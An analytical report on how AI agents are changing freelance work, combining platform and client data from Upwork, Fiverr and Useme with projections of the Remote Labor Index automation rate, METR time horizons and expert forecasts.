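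A study of agents would need a comparison group of freelancers whose work agents can't do. Such work is becoming harder to find among projects delivered as computer files, though photography of real events, such as weddings, might still qualify.

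## What platforms, clients and freelancers report

Freelance platforms publish results every quarter, so their figures cover the months in which agents improved fastest. Upwork (2026) reported in November that clients spent $914 million on work in the third quarter, down from $966 million in the second. Other companies count job posts and contracts or interview clients. These accounts describe what changed, but without a comparison group they can't show how much of the change AI caused. Most of the companies also sell to freelancers, clients or AI users, which may influence what they publish.

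### Fewer clients, higher average spending

After the first quarter of 2026, Upwork told investors that AI had reduced client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. More than half the projects in the Remote Labor Index would fall in that range, since their median price was $200. Upwork has data on every contract on its site, so its statement deserves some weight. But its executives may prefer this explanation to less flattering ones, such as clients leaving for a rival.

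Upwork's third-quarter revenue fell 8.0 percent from a year earlier to $185.6 million, according to RTTNews' *Upwork Inc. Q3 Profit Advances* (2026), and the company expected a further drop to between $169 million and $177 million in the fourth quarter. Upwork described the third quarter as a "rotation toward higher-value, more complex work and larger clients". Profit rose from $29.3 million to $31.8 million, but the company had cut about a quarter of its staff in May, so the higher profit isn't a sign of stronger demand.

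Total spending on Upwork fell during the quarter, even as the average per client reached a record $5,418. finanzen.at nevertheless credits the move to larger jobs with expanding total spending. In June, 763,000 clients had spent an average of $5,230 over the year, or about $3.99 billion altogether. If annual spending was no higher in September, an average of $5,418 means that Upwork had at most about 737,000 clients.

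Fiverr has lost a much larger share of its customers. It had 3.7 million buyers in September 2024 and 3.3 million a year later (Fiverr, 2025). By September 2026 it had 2.4 million, according to IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026). The average buyer spent $373 over the year, up 12.9 percent, and IT Business Net concludes that the money hasn't vanished.

Total spending fell by about 18 percent, based on multiplying the change in buyers by the change in spending per buyer, (2.4 / 3.3) × 1.129 ≈ 0.82. Because the buyer counts are rounded, the true fall could be from 15 to 21 percent.

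The loss of small buyers could explain the whole increase in average spending per buyer. If the 2.4 million buyers of 2026 had all bought the year before and each spent the same amount in both years, the 900,000 who left would have spent roughly $220 each. Their departure alone would then have raised the average to $373. In reality, some buyers were new and others changed their spending.

Growth in large projects is too small to make up for the loss. Fiverr reported that the value of transactions above $1,000 rose 22.8 percent in 2025. These transactions make up about 15 percent of the value on the site, so their growth adds only about 3 percent to the total.

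Fiverr's decline also began before agents could do much. Its number of buyers peaked at 4.2 million in 2021 and 2022 and had fallen to 3.1 million by the end of 2025, according to *Генеративный ИИ разорвал фриланс надвое* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews. Fiverr then lost about 700,000 more in nine months. The faster decline is consistent with the spread of better AI, but also with the changes in Google search that Fiverr's chief executive blamed for his lowered forecast.

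### Writing, translation and work for beginners

Huxiu cites counts of Upwork job posts from Vollna, which sells software that helps freelancers find jobs on the platform. In 2025, posts fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, with drops of 32 percent in writing, 20 percent in translation and 27 percent in IT and networking. The main cause of the decline across much of the site must have been something other than AI's ability to do the work, because posts fell more in IT than in translation, even though language models are much better at translating a document than at looking after a company's network.

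Job posts also fell much faster than spending. Vollna counted 19.1 percent fewer posts in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while IT Business Net reports that spending on Upwork fell about 4 percent in the second quarter. The missing posts may have been mostly for small jobs, or for jobs that would never have led to a hire. Larger contracts may also have made up for some of the lost posts.

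Posts labelled entry-level fell more sharply than the overall market, dropping 29.3 percent from 106,485 to 75,268 in the first half of 2026. If they had fallen at the same rate as the market, there would have been about 86,000, so the general decline accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop. The remaining 11,000 or so posts are the extra loss for beginners.

The entry-level share of posts had already dropped from nearly 15 percent in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025. The drop is so abrupt that clients may have started using the label differently. For example, a client who expects every applicant to use AI might ask for an intermediate freelancer to do the same simple job.

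New work with AI offers beginners few openings. Among IT and networking job posts that involve AI, about 4 percent are entry-level and nearly 47 percent are for experts. Huxiu describes a $1,000 job from September 2026 to automate a business process with AI. The client wanted at least two years' experience with n8n, a tool that connects programs, and proof that the freelancer had dealt with real system failures.

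In Poland, Useme handles contracts and payments for freelancers who have often found their clients elsewhere, so its figures describe work that clients bought. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports on nearly 125,000 contracts from the year to September 2026. The number of contracts fell 12 percent for copywriting and 14 percent for translation. Useme's chief executive, Przemysław Głośny, says clients now give simple jobs in these fields to AI.

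The median copywriting contract rose in value by more than 22 percent. Głośny sees a move from small texts to larger projects, but part of the rise may have come from the loss of cheap contracts, even if copywriters' prices stayed the same. If all the missing contracts had been the cheapest ones, the new median would be the contract that used to rank above 56 percent of the others instead of 50 percent.

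Programming contracts on Useme grew by almost 60 percent, and Głośny gives two explanations. AI has made small software projects affordable for companies that once couldn't pay for them. Polish software firms have also cut staff, and many of the programmers who left now freelance. Their move adds freelance contracts without adding to the total amount of programming work, so the growth in contracts may overstate how much work AI has created for programmers.

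### Bigger budgets for AI-related work

AI-related work on Upwork amounts to roughly $330 million a year, according to IT Business Net, or about 8 percent of client spending. Huxiu reports that it grew by more than 40 percent in the year to early 2026. Growth at that rate adds about $24 million a quarter, but total spending fell by about $40 million in the second quarter, which implies that spending on everything else fell by about $64 million, or 7 percent. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different months and some of the growth may be ordinary work that clients now describe as AI-related.

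The November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork compares these jobs with similar work that doesn't involve AI. Both companies gain if AI appears to create work for people, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork sells access to the people. OpenAI's summary emphasizes larger budgets and new combinations of skills. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), an article on an Indian business site, gives the figures and their limits:

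| Measure | AI-related work compared with other work | Jobs included |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price budget | about 52% higher | Posts with a fixed price |
| Hourly rate, middle of the posted range | 1.5% higher | Posts with an hourly rate |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days | about 41% more | Hourly contracts with some recorded work |

The researchers compared jobs from the same subcategory and month, using data up to April 2026. They removed the most expensive 1 percent of posts so that a few huge budgets couldn't distort the result.

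A larger budget raises a freelancer's hourly pay only if the hours grow by a smaller percentage than the budget. If a developer is paid $500 for a website that takes 20 hours, she earns $25 an hour. An AI-related version with a 52 percent higher budget pays $760. If it takes 41 percent longer, or about 28 hours, she earns about $27 an hour, so most of the extra money pays for extra time. If it takes 31 hours, she earns less per hour than she did on the original job.

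This example combines budgets from fixed-price jobs with hours from hourly contracts, which the study kept separate and which may differ in other ways. The study also recorded what clients offered, which may not match what they paid. Even so, the 1.5 percent difference in posted hourly rates suggests that clients offer little extra for an hour of AI-related work.

Upwork's own research puts the premium much higher. *Future Workforce Index 2026*, published in July, reports that freelancers who do AI work earn 34 percent more per hour than those who don't. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, put the premium at 36 percent in March, and the company's earlier *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* put it above 40 percent.

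Much of the gap between 34 and 1.5 percent probably comes from the different mix of work in each group. For example, programmers might earn $50 an hour and writers $20, with or without AI. If programmers do 80 percent of the AI work and 40 percent of the other work, AI work pays an average of $44 an hour and other work $32. That is a 38 percent premium, although no freelancer would earn more by taking up AI. OpenAI and Upwork largely removed this effect by comparing jobs within the same subcategory.

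They may have removed some of the real premium as well. A client who posts a range of $20 to $60 might pay an AI specialist $50 and another developer $35, but the midpoint would be $40 for both. Comparing what similar freelancers earned with and without AI would measure the premium better than either figure.

#### Two kinds of AI work

Upwork divides AI-related work by how freelancers use the technology. In the *Future Workforce Index*, earnings per contract fell 13 percent in generative AI and creative production, although the number of new contracts nearly doubled. In what Upwork calls AI-augmented professional services, where specialists use AI within an established field, volume grew 72 percent and earnings rose 22 percent. Upwork concludes that work requiring judgment is gaining value, while work that mostly involves operating the tool may be losing it.

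Upwork does not make clear whether the 22 percent increase refers to earnings per contract or total earnings. If it refers to earnings per contract, total spending on these services more than doubled (1.72 × 1.22 ≈ 2.10). If it refers to total earnings, average earnings per contract fell by about 29 percent (1.22 / 1.72 ≈ 0.71), and the contrast between the two kinds of work would disappear. The first reading is more likely because Upwork presents the services as an example of rising value.

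A language model sorted the jobs into these groups, and it may be more likely to classify a job as complex when the description is long and detailed. Long, well-paid jobs usually have such descriptions, so complex work could appear to pay better partly because of how the model sorted it. Upwork also benefits from the conclusion, because clients who believe that AI needs expert judgment have a reason to hire experts on Upwork.

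Competition may explain part of the fall in earnings per contract. Freelancer, another large marketplace, found in 2025 that projects involving generative AI attracted 1.88 times as many bids as ordinary ones, according to Huxiu. In Fiverr's surveys, the share of freelancers who use AI tools rose from 63 percent in 2024 to 76 percent in 2025, so it is hard to charge extra for knowing how to use them.

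Some experienced freelancers have done well by working faster. Upwork gives the example of Marcus Grimm, who has worked in marketing automation for more than 20 years. With AI, he needs 5 hours a week per client instead of 10, so he has gone from about four clients to eight. He also charges some new clients 20 percent more per hour, but their weekly bills are still 40 percent lower than 10 hours at his old rate would cost. Upwork chose him to illustrate success, and his results depend on finding twice as many clients, which freelancers in a shrinking market can't all do.

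AI has also created work for people who repair its output. According to Huxiu, Upwork reported in August 2026 that such projects had grown 70 percent in a year. There were 8.3 times as many in software development as in 2023, and 7.9 times as many in design. Huxiu gives the example of a client who once hired an illustrator for a whole children's book, but might now generate the pictures with AI and pay someone to make the characters consistent and prepare the pages for printing. Each job would count as one contract, although the second may involve much less paid work.

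### Graphics and video

The sources show that writing and translation have shrunk, but their findings on graphics differ. Zerocoder, a Russian online school, has publicized an older count of 5 million Upwork posts, and the Russian business magazine Inc. Russia gives the count's results by category. *In-Demand Skills 2026* (Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu, 2026) uses Upwork's records of what freelancers earned from American clients.

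| Source | What it measures | Writing | Translation | Graphics | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc. Russia | Upwork posts, November 2022 to February 2024 | down a third | down almost 20% | up 8–10%, including web design | up 39% |
| Huxiu, citing Vollna | Upwork posts, 2025 | down 32% | down 20% | 11 of 12 categories fell | no separate figure |
| Liu and colleagues | Freelancers' earnings from US clients, 2025 | no figure | no figure | no decrease for illustration or image editing | no decrease for video editing |
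| Rzeczpospolita, citing Useme | Contracts in Poland, year to September 2026 | down 12% | down 14% | up 4% | up more than two-thirds |

The growth in graphics can be consistent with Demirci and colleagues' estimate that image generators reduced graphic design posts by 18 percent, because that estimate is relative to a comparison group that included video. In the older Upwork count, graphics grew by about 9 percent and video by 39 percent, so graphics fell about 22 percent relative to video (1.09 / 1.39 ≈ 0.78). Designers could have had more work than before but less than they would have had without AI.

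Posts, contracts and earnings can also move in different directions. Suppose 100 cafés stop posting $50 jobs for menus and posters, while 10 companies each post a $1,000 job for a set of advertisements. Posts fall by 90 and spending rises by $5,000. Vollna would report a decline in this market, while Liu and colleagues would find growth.

Video work has grown in every count that lists it separately, even though AI can now generate video. Growth has been fastest where freelancers use AI themselves. Liu and colleagues report that earnings from AI video generation and editing rose 329 percent in 2025. Freelancehunt, a Ukrainian marketplace, counted 137 percent more posts for AI video in Poland in the year to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita. Both increases may have started from small amounts. Liu and colleagues included any skill that earned freelancers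 at least $100,000 in a year, and a skill that reached that minimum by growing 329 percent would have started at about $23,000.

AI may be increasing demand for video by making it cheaper to produce, so companies order films they couldn't afford before. On Useme, social media specialists get fewer jobs writing posts and more jobs editing video. Clients ask for skill in generating images or video with AI in nearly one in ten listings for video production, more than three times the share a year earlier. Most of the listings still don't mention this skill, so much of the growth in demand may reflect the popularity of short videos.

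Video work can grow without prices rising. Earnings per contract fell in Upwork's generative creative category, which presumably includes much of the AI video work. Vollna found that the median upper limit of clients' hourly budgets for expert work in writing, design and marketing fell by about $5 in 2025.

On Useme, by contrast, the median value of a graphics contract rose by 18 percent. The number of contracts also grew, so a loss of cheap jobs alone can't explain the increase. Polish designers may be charging more, or they may be taking on larger projects at the same or a lower hourly rate. Useme's figures don't show which, because they don't include hours worked.

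### What clients say about hiring people and AI

Anthropic economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews at 58 American firms, from dental practices to investment funds, according to *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel*, an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. Nine firms said they had cut contractors, including programmers, customer service staff and lawyers. One financial company had let go well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad.

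Employees were much less likely than contractors to be dismissed. Only two firms had fully automated a job and laid off the person who held it, although about two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Firms had often outsourced the contractors' work, such as reviewing contracts or answering customers' questions, because it was easy to describe. The economists argue that if a company can hand a task to a contractor abroad, it can also hand it to AI.

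All 58 firms were Anthropic customers, and the economists say the sample is neither random nor representative. Firms that tried AI and gave up on it are probably missing, so the share that cut contractors may be lower among businesses in general. Many of these contractors did steady outsourced work, which differs from a one-off project on Fiverr. The interviews show that some clients replace contractors with AI, but not how common this is.

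Other evidence from clients is thin. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, says that most firms in a recent survey of nearly 6,000 executives reported little measurable impact from AI so far. Ryan Stevens of the finance company Ramp also writes in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) that little is known about how businesses' spending on AI affects their use of labor.

Some clients now use AI to hire. In March 2026, Upwork's CEO, Hayden Brown, said that AI agents were visiting the site, trying to create accounts and posting jobs for people to do work the agents couldn't finish (Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). She said there were few of them and they weren't very good at hiring, because they didn't understand the work well enough to describe it. Tests of agents mostly supply a complete brief, so they don't measure the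 ability to describe work, which is a different skill from doing it.

Brown also told Edgecliffe-Johnson that agents in Upwork's 2025 experiments had been "highly incapable" of completing work alone, and that bringing in a freelancer raised completion rates by 70 percent or more. In UpBench, a round of feedback from a person raised GPT-5's success rate by 71 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 62 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had done best alone, improved by only 29 percent. If Brown was describing the same experiments, she chose the most favorable result.

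In 2026 Upwork also launched a connection that lets any compatible AI tool, not only ChatGPT, hire freelancers and manage their work. In the autumn it added Upwork Now, which looks for freelancers who can start immediately. Upwork says early clients typically hired in under 30 minutes, but that figure excludes clients who took more than an hour or never hired anyone. A client whose agent gets stuck on a website can now ask it to find a developer, who may be hired only for the part the agent couldn't do.

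## Projecting the automation rate forward

A client whose agent fails at a job today may not need a freelancer for the same job next year, so how fast agents improve matters as well as how good they are now. The Center for AI Safety says the top score on the Remote Labor Index doubles every three months, according to Welingelichte Kringen. That roughly matches the past year, but the doubling can't continue for long because scores are capped at 100 percent.

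The dates in the first part of this section come from drawing lines through published scores and extending them. They are arithmetic, not forecasts.

### The doubling time

The best agent passed 6 of the 240 projects on 30 October 2025. The best agent in the ranking of 10 November 2026 passed 99, or 16.5 times as many. The score therefore doubled slightly more than four times in 376 days:

doubling time = 376 / log₂(99 / 6) ≈ 93 days, or about 3.1 months

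If the score kept doubling at this pace, it would reach 82.5 percent on about 11 February 2027 and 100 percent on about 9 March, less than four months after the November ranking. The doubling could not continue past that point, because by the middle of June the best agent would have to pass more than 480 projects, and there are only 240.

Constant doubling described the first year quite well. It would have put the score at 16.0 percent in early July 2026, and the actual score was 15.8 percent. An agent that fails nearly every project has many failures left to turn into passes. After 99 passes, only 141 projects remain, and growth has to slow as they run out.

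### An S-curve

A curve that starts like an exponential and flattens near 100 percent is more realistic. The usual way to draw one is to let the odds of success, rather than the score, grow at a constant rate. The odds are passes divided by failures, and they rose from 6/234 (0.026) to 99/141 (0.70), doubling every 79 days.

In logarithms, the curve is a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t

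Here p is the automation rate and t is the number of days since 30 October 2025. The two scores give a = −3.66 and b = 0.0088, using natural logarithms. At a projected rate of 80 percent, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is 1.39, so t = (1.39 + 3.66) / 0.0088, or about 574 days, which falls in late May 2027.

| Automation rate | Constant doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | early December 2026 | about 20 December 2026 |
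| 80% | early February 2027 | late May 2027 |
| 90% | late February 2027 | late August 2027 |
| 95% | early March 2027 | late November 2027 |
| 100% | about 9 March 2027 | never |

The automation rate would follow an S-curve if most projects were of middling difficulty, a few were very easy or very hard, and agents' ability grew steadily. The rate would rise slowly as agents became able to complete the few easy projects, quickly as they reached the many in the middle, and slowly again as they reached the few hard ones. Nobody has shown that the difficulty of the 240 projects is distributed this way, so the S-curve is an assumption.

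The first and last scores define the curve, so the scores in between are a better test of it, and they fall below it. The curve gives 6.9 percent for the end of February 2026, when the record was 4.2 percent, and 18.7 percent for early July, when the record was 15.8 percent. Progress was therefore slower than the curve at first and faster later. A line through only the February and November scores is steeper and reaches 90 percent in early July 2027 instead of late August. But the researchers gave agents more time, better software and a critic between February and July, which may explain some of the extra speed.

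The July score was provisional at first because, as The Decoder noted, the Center had evaluated Claude Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, says American export controls had interrupted the tests. The first published score, 16.1 percent, corresponds to 35 passes out of 218. It would have been 14.6 percent if the model had failed the other 22 projects. The model's later total of 38 passes suggests that it passed three of them.

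### How much depends on a few numbers

Scale AI publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate. An interval matters most for the first score, which is based on only six passed projects out of 240. On a different set of 240 similar projects, the same agent might easily have passed 3 or 12. A standard 95 percent margin of error (the Wilson interval, which works for small counts) runs from 1.2 to 5.3 percent. The rate doubled every 2.4 months if it truly started at 1.2 percent, and every 4.2 months if it started at 5.3 percent.

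Sampling error matters less for the latest score, where the same kind of margin runs from 35 to 48 percent. But that score comes from a single model, Fable 5.2. Without it, the best result in November would be Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3 percent, which gives a doubling time of 4.0 months. Opus 5.5 had been available since September, and counting only up to its release gives 3.5 months. Fable 5.2 may indicate what other developers will release in a few months, or it may be unusually good at this kind of work.

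Another problem is that the first score was published months after the work it measured. If we count from mid-June 2025, when the agent did most of that work, the same rise took almost 17 months, and the doubling time was 4.2 months.

| Assumption | Doubling time so far | S-curve reaches 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores and dates | 3.1 months | December 2026 | May 2027 | August 2027 |
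| True starting score was 1.2% | 2.4 months | December 2026 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
| True starting score was 5.3% | 4.2 months | January 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| Rise began in June 2025 | 4.2 months | January 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| Fable 5.2 left out | 4.0 months | June 2027 | January 2028 | May 2028 |

All of these lines reach 80 percent by early 2028, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they are all based on the assumption that the odds will keep growing as fast as in the first year.

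Changes to the set-up are one reason they might not. Suppose the July 2026 set-up would have doubled the first agent's passes from 6 to 12. The models alone would then have needed about 4.1 months to double the score, and the curve would reach 90 percent in November 2027. Researchers can add a critic only once, but they can keep raising budgets. The Center hasn't yet published a study of how much more money would help.

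The last projects to be automated may also be the hardest, and some may need a skill that agents lack altogether, such as hearing music well enough to write it down. If a tenth of the projects stay out of reach, the curve flattens at 90 percent instead of 100. It then reaches 80 percent in July 2027 instead of May, and never reaches 90. Even a ceiling of 70 percent would delay the 50 percent mark only from December to early January. The scores so far fit all of these cases, because the curves separate only after the halfway point.

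Even an agent as good as the professionals might not score 100 percent, because, as on GDPval, the judges would sometimes prefer the original.

Benchmark scores can also rise faster than AI's economic impact, and Hong and colleagues give several reasons why. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on a particular test. The Remote Labor Index avoids the first problem by paying people to judge the work, and it keeps most of its projects private. But developers can still train on similar projects, and they have more reason to do so now that Anthropic advertises its score.

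The next few rankings will test the curve. Based on the published scores and dates, it projects a best score of about 61 percent on 10 February 2027. If the best score were still in the forties by then, it would mean that progress had slowed sharply or that Fable 5.2's jump was a one-off.

### Forecasting by the length of a task

Many forecasts of AI progress use a different measure, the time horizon. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The researchers time people with the right expertise as they do a set of tasks, then give the same tasks to a model. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it completes half of the tasks.

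The researchers find the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In a simple version, the odds that a model completes a task of length t are

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where h is the 50 percent horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has odds of 1 to 1 on a two-hour task. It has odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, on a half-hour task, and 1 to 2, or 33 percent, on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore only half an hour. A client who can't check the work closely should care more about the 80 percent horizon.

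The measure is useful because task length predicts success well on these tasks. METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any single step.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up so much of developers' computing budgets that they can't keep increasing its share as quickly.

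These numbers cover a narrow set of tasks. METR built the original suite from software and reasoning problems, but *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that people share the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of all knowledge workers.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes METR's November 2026 update to its tests. The new version includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning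 works best when a computer can check the answer, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when a person has to judge the work.

The top score on the Remote Labor Index has risen quickly even though human judges grade the work. Progress on freelance projects may therefore not be slower just because clients decide for themselves whether the work is good.

#### Why task length doesn't predict success on freelance projects

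The automation rate can be projected from the time horizon under the simplifying assumption that an agent can do every project shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The working times in the index follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. A score of 2.5 percent would then mean a horizon of about 48 minutes, and a score of 41.3 percent would mean about 8.5 hours. The horizon would therefore have doubled every 3.6 months, the same pace as on METR's tasks. At that rate, the agent would reach 80 percent of projects in June 2027, with a horizon of about 36 hours.

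The match must be largely a coincidence. An agent with a sharp 8.5-hour limit would have passed the short projects and failed the long ones, but when the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The Center concluded that time horizons work in narrower fields such as coding but fit these projects poorly, and it kept the automation rate as its main measure.

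A project's length is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, partly because a project can take a person a long time for reasons that don't affect a computer, such as repetition. Drawing 200 similar icons takes a designer days, but an agent that can draw one can probably draw the rest. Retouching a photograph may take only half an hour but depend on an eye for detail that the agent lacks.

The Center published its analysis in July 2026, when the best model had passed 38 projects. Each of the several length groups had only a handful of passes, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect of length. The Center also says the pattern may change as models improve.

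METR's doubling time can't yet be converted into a date for freelance automation, and freelancers can't assume that a 40-hour project will be safe for longer than a 4-hour one.

### Slower progress in daily work

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam, a writer who criticizes forecasts of rapid AI progress, compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. He finds that the length of research task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. He attributes the exaggeration to tests that favor clear-cut tasks a computer can grade over the messier work people do all day.

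OpenAI's figures partly support him. Between March and October, its agents' odds of success doubled about every 4.6 months on research tasks of two to four hours, and every 3.8 months on tasks of four to eight hours. On the Remote Labor Index, they doubled every 2.6 months. If the two groups of research tasks are treated as 3 and 6 hours long, the 50 percent horizon rose from a little under an hour to about 2 hours 20 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, which is slower than on METR's tasks but still fast.

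If the odds on the Remote Labor Index grew from now on only as fast as those on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the S-curve would reach 80 percent in about October 2027 and 90 percent in about April 2028, each a delay of less than a year.

AI progress also appears to be speeding up. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic and found AI capabilities there advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Zvi thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, could be less than a year away.

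The slope of the S-curve already includes most of this acceleration, because the faster period began in October 2025, the same month as the first score on the index. Doubling the slope to account for it would be a mistake. The curve would be too slow only if progress sped up again.

### What forecasters expect

The Center for AI Safety has suggested that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. It gave no date and did not define remote work in the statement that Welingelichte Kringen quotes. The index alone can't support such a broad claim because it leaves out collaboration, long assignments and conversations with clients.

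On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, 20 traders had bet on the best score at the end of 2026. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* showed these odds in February 2026, when the record was about 4 percent:

| Best score on 31 December 2026 | Traders' probability |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 26% |
| 20 to 30% | 24% |
| 30 to 40% | 18% |
| 40 to 50% | 11% |
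| 50% or more | 22% |

The traders' median was about 30 percent, so they expected very fast progress but still somewhat underestimated it. They gave a one-in-three chance to a score of 40 percent or more. However, the November result may not count, because the rules exclude a score if the computing cost more than a person would have charged for the same work. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so a budget like the $150 that Fable 5 had in July could come close to that limit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, makes the final decision.

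A second question, Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, gave 2027 a 65 percent chance and 2028 a 19 percent chance. These odds agree with the S-curve, but only seven people had traded, and in March 2026 they still gave a 2 percent chance to 2025, which had already ended.

Larger surveys with broader questions produce much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial system must outperform the top tenth of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before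 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047.

An agent could pass nine in ten freelance projects long before it met the panel's definition of AGI, so a forecast of AGI in 2050 doesn't contradict a very high score on the index in 2027. To pass a project on the index, an agent has to do self-contained work with a complete brief as well as one ordinary professional would. The panel's definition covers every office profession and compares the system with the best people in each.

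The 2025 survey run by the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest drew people who expected advanced AI sooner. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. People who expected it by 2030 predicted developments in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so the first year of results gives little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

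#### How earlier forecasts did

Participants in that survey were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Three AI Futures Project staff members finished in the top 41 of 413 participants, although two had predicted too much progress on a test of AI research, and the third on a test of programming. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track the idea that automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. Its questions are therefore more informative about coding and research than about freelance design or translation.

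The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has tended to underestimate AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report on its late 2025 survey, says benchmark results outpaced most forecasters' expectations. In April 2026, when the longest 80 percent time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, the panel's median expert predicted that the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

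Forecasters have thus been roughly right or too cautious about test scores, which is a reason to take the S-curve's dates for the index seriously. Their record on test scores is much weaker evidence of how quickly clients will use the agents. People overestimated how much AI would matter to the public in 2025, and Naam makes a similar complaint about its usefulness at work.

### How quickly businesses use AI

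The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how much of Americans' working time AI would assist. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reports that the experts, answering before November 2025, expected 4 percent of working hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. Many US working hours go to physical work, such as nursing or construction. Even so, the experts expected the share to grow 4.5 times in about five years, while the top score on the Remote Labor Index grew 16.5 times in one year.

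Most surveys count a business as an adopter even if it uses AI very little, so adoption can be widespread but have little effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compiles several surveys from 2025 and 2026. They show that many firms use AI, with American firms ahead of those in Britain, Germany and Australia. The share of people who say they use it at work has mostly risen, although some recent surveys show a decline. Firms expect to use more AI over the next three years in every application surveyed except text generation. This may be because firms that want AI for writing already have it, which would fit the early losses among freelance writers.

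The Lab also tracks 12 indicators of explosive growth caused by AI, such as productivity and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. As of May 2026, it found strong evidence in two, mild evidence in three and none in seven. The indicators are meant to detect a complete change in the economy, so the lack of evidence in most of them doesn't rule out large effects in a small market such as freelance translation.

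Economists expect AI's overall economic effect to stay modest for some years. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists and several hundred other people between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent or so that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which is updated continually, the median forecast is that total American employment will rise 1 percent by 2027 and fall 4 percent by 2035.

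#### Why clients lag behind the technology

According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predictions about AI and work differ so much because forecasters have to estimate how fast AI improves and spreads, how well it substitutes for people, how firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost. For a freelance project, several of these factors affect whether it is worth trying an agent before hiring someone.

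Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $200. An agent costs $50 to run, and checking its work takes half an hour that the client values at $30. If the agent fails, the client still has to pay the freelancer. The expected saving from trying the agent first is

saving = s × $200 − $80

where s is the agent's chance of success. At the 2.5 percent of October 2025, the client would lose $75 on average. At 41.3 percent she would save about $3, which hardly justifies the bother. At 80 percent she would save $80. So a rational client might ignore agents for a year while they improved enormously, and then start using them within a few months. The numbers are invented, apart from the success rates and the $50, which was the default budget in July's tests. A chatbot subscription would lower the cost a great deal, probably along with the chance of success.

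The cost of checking falls most slowly, because a client doesn't read architectural drawings any faster when models improve. She could check less as she came to trust the agent, but one expensive mistake can undo that trust.

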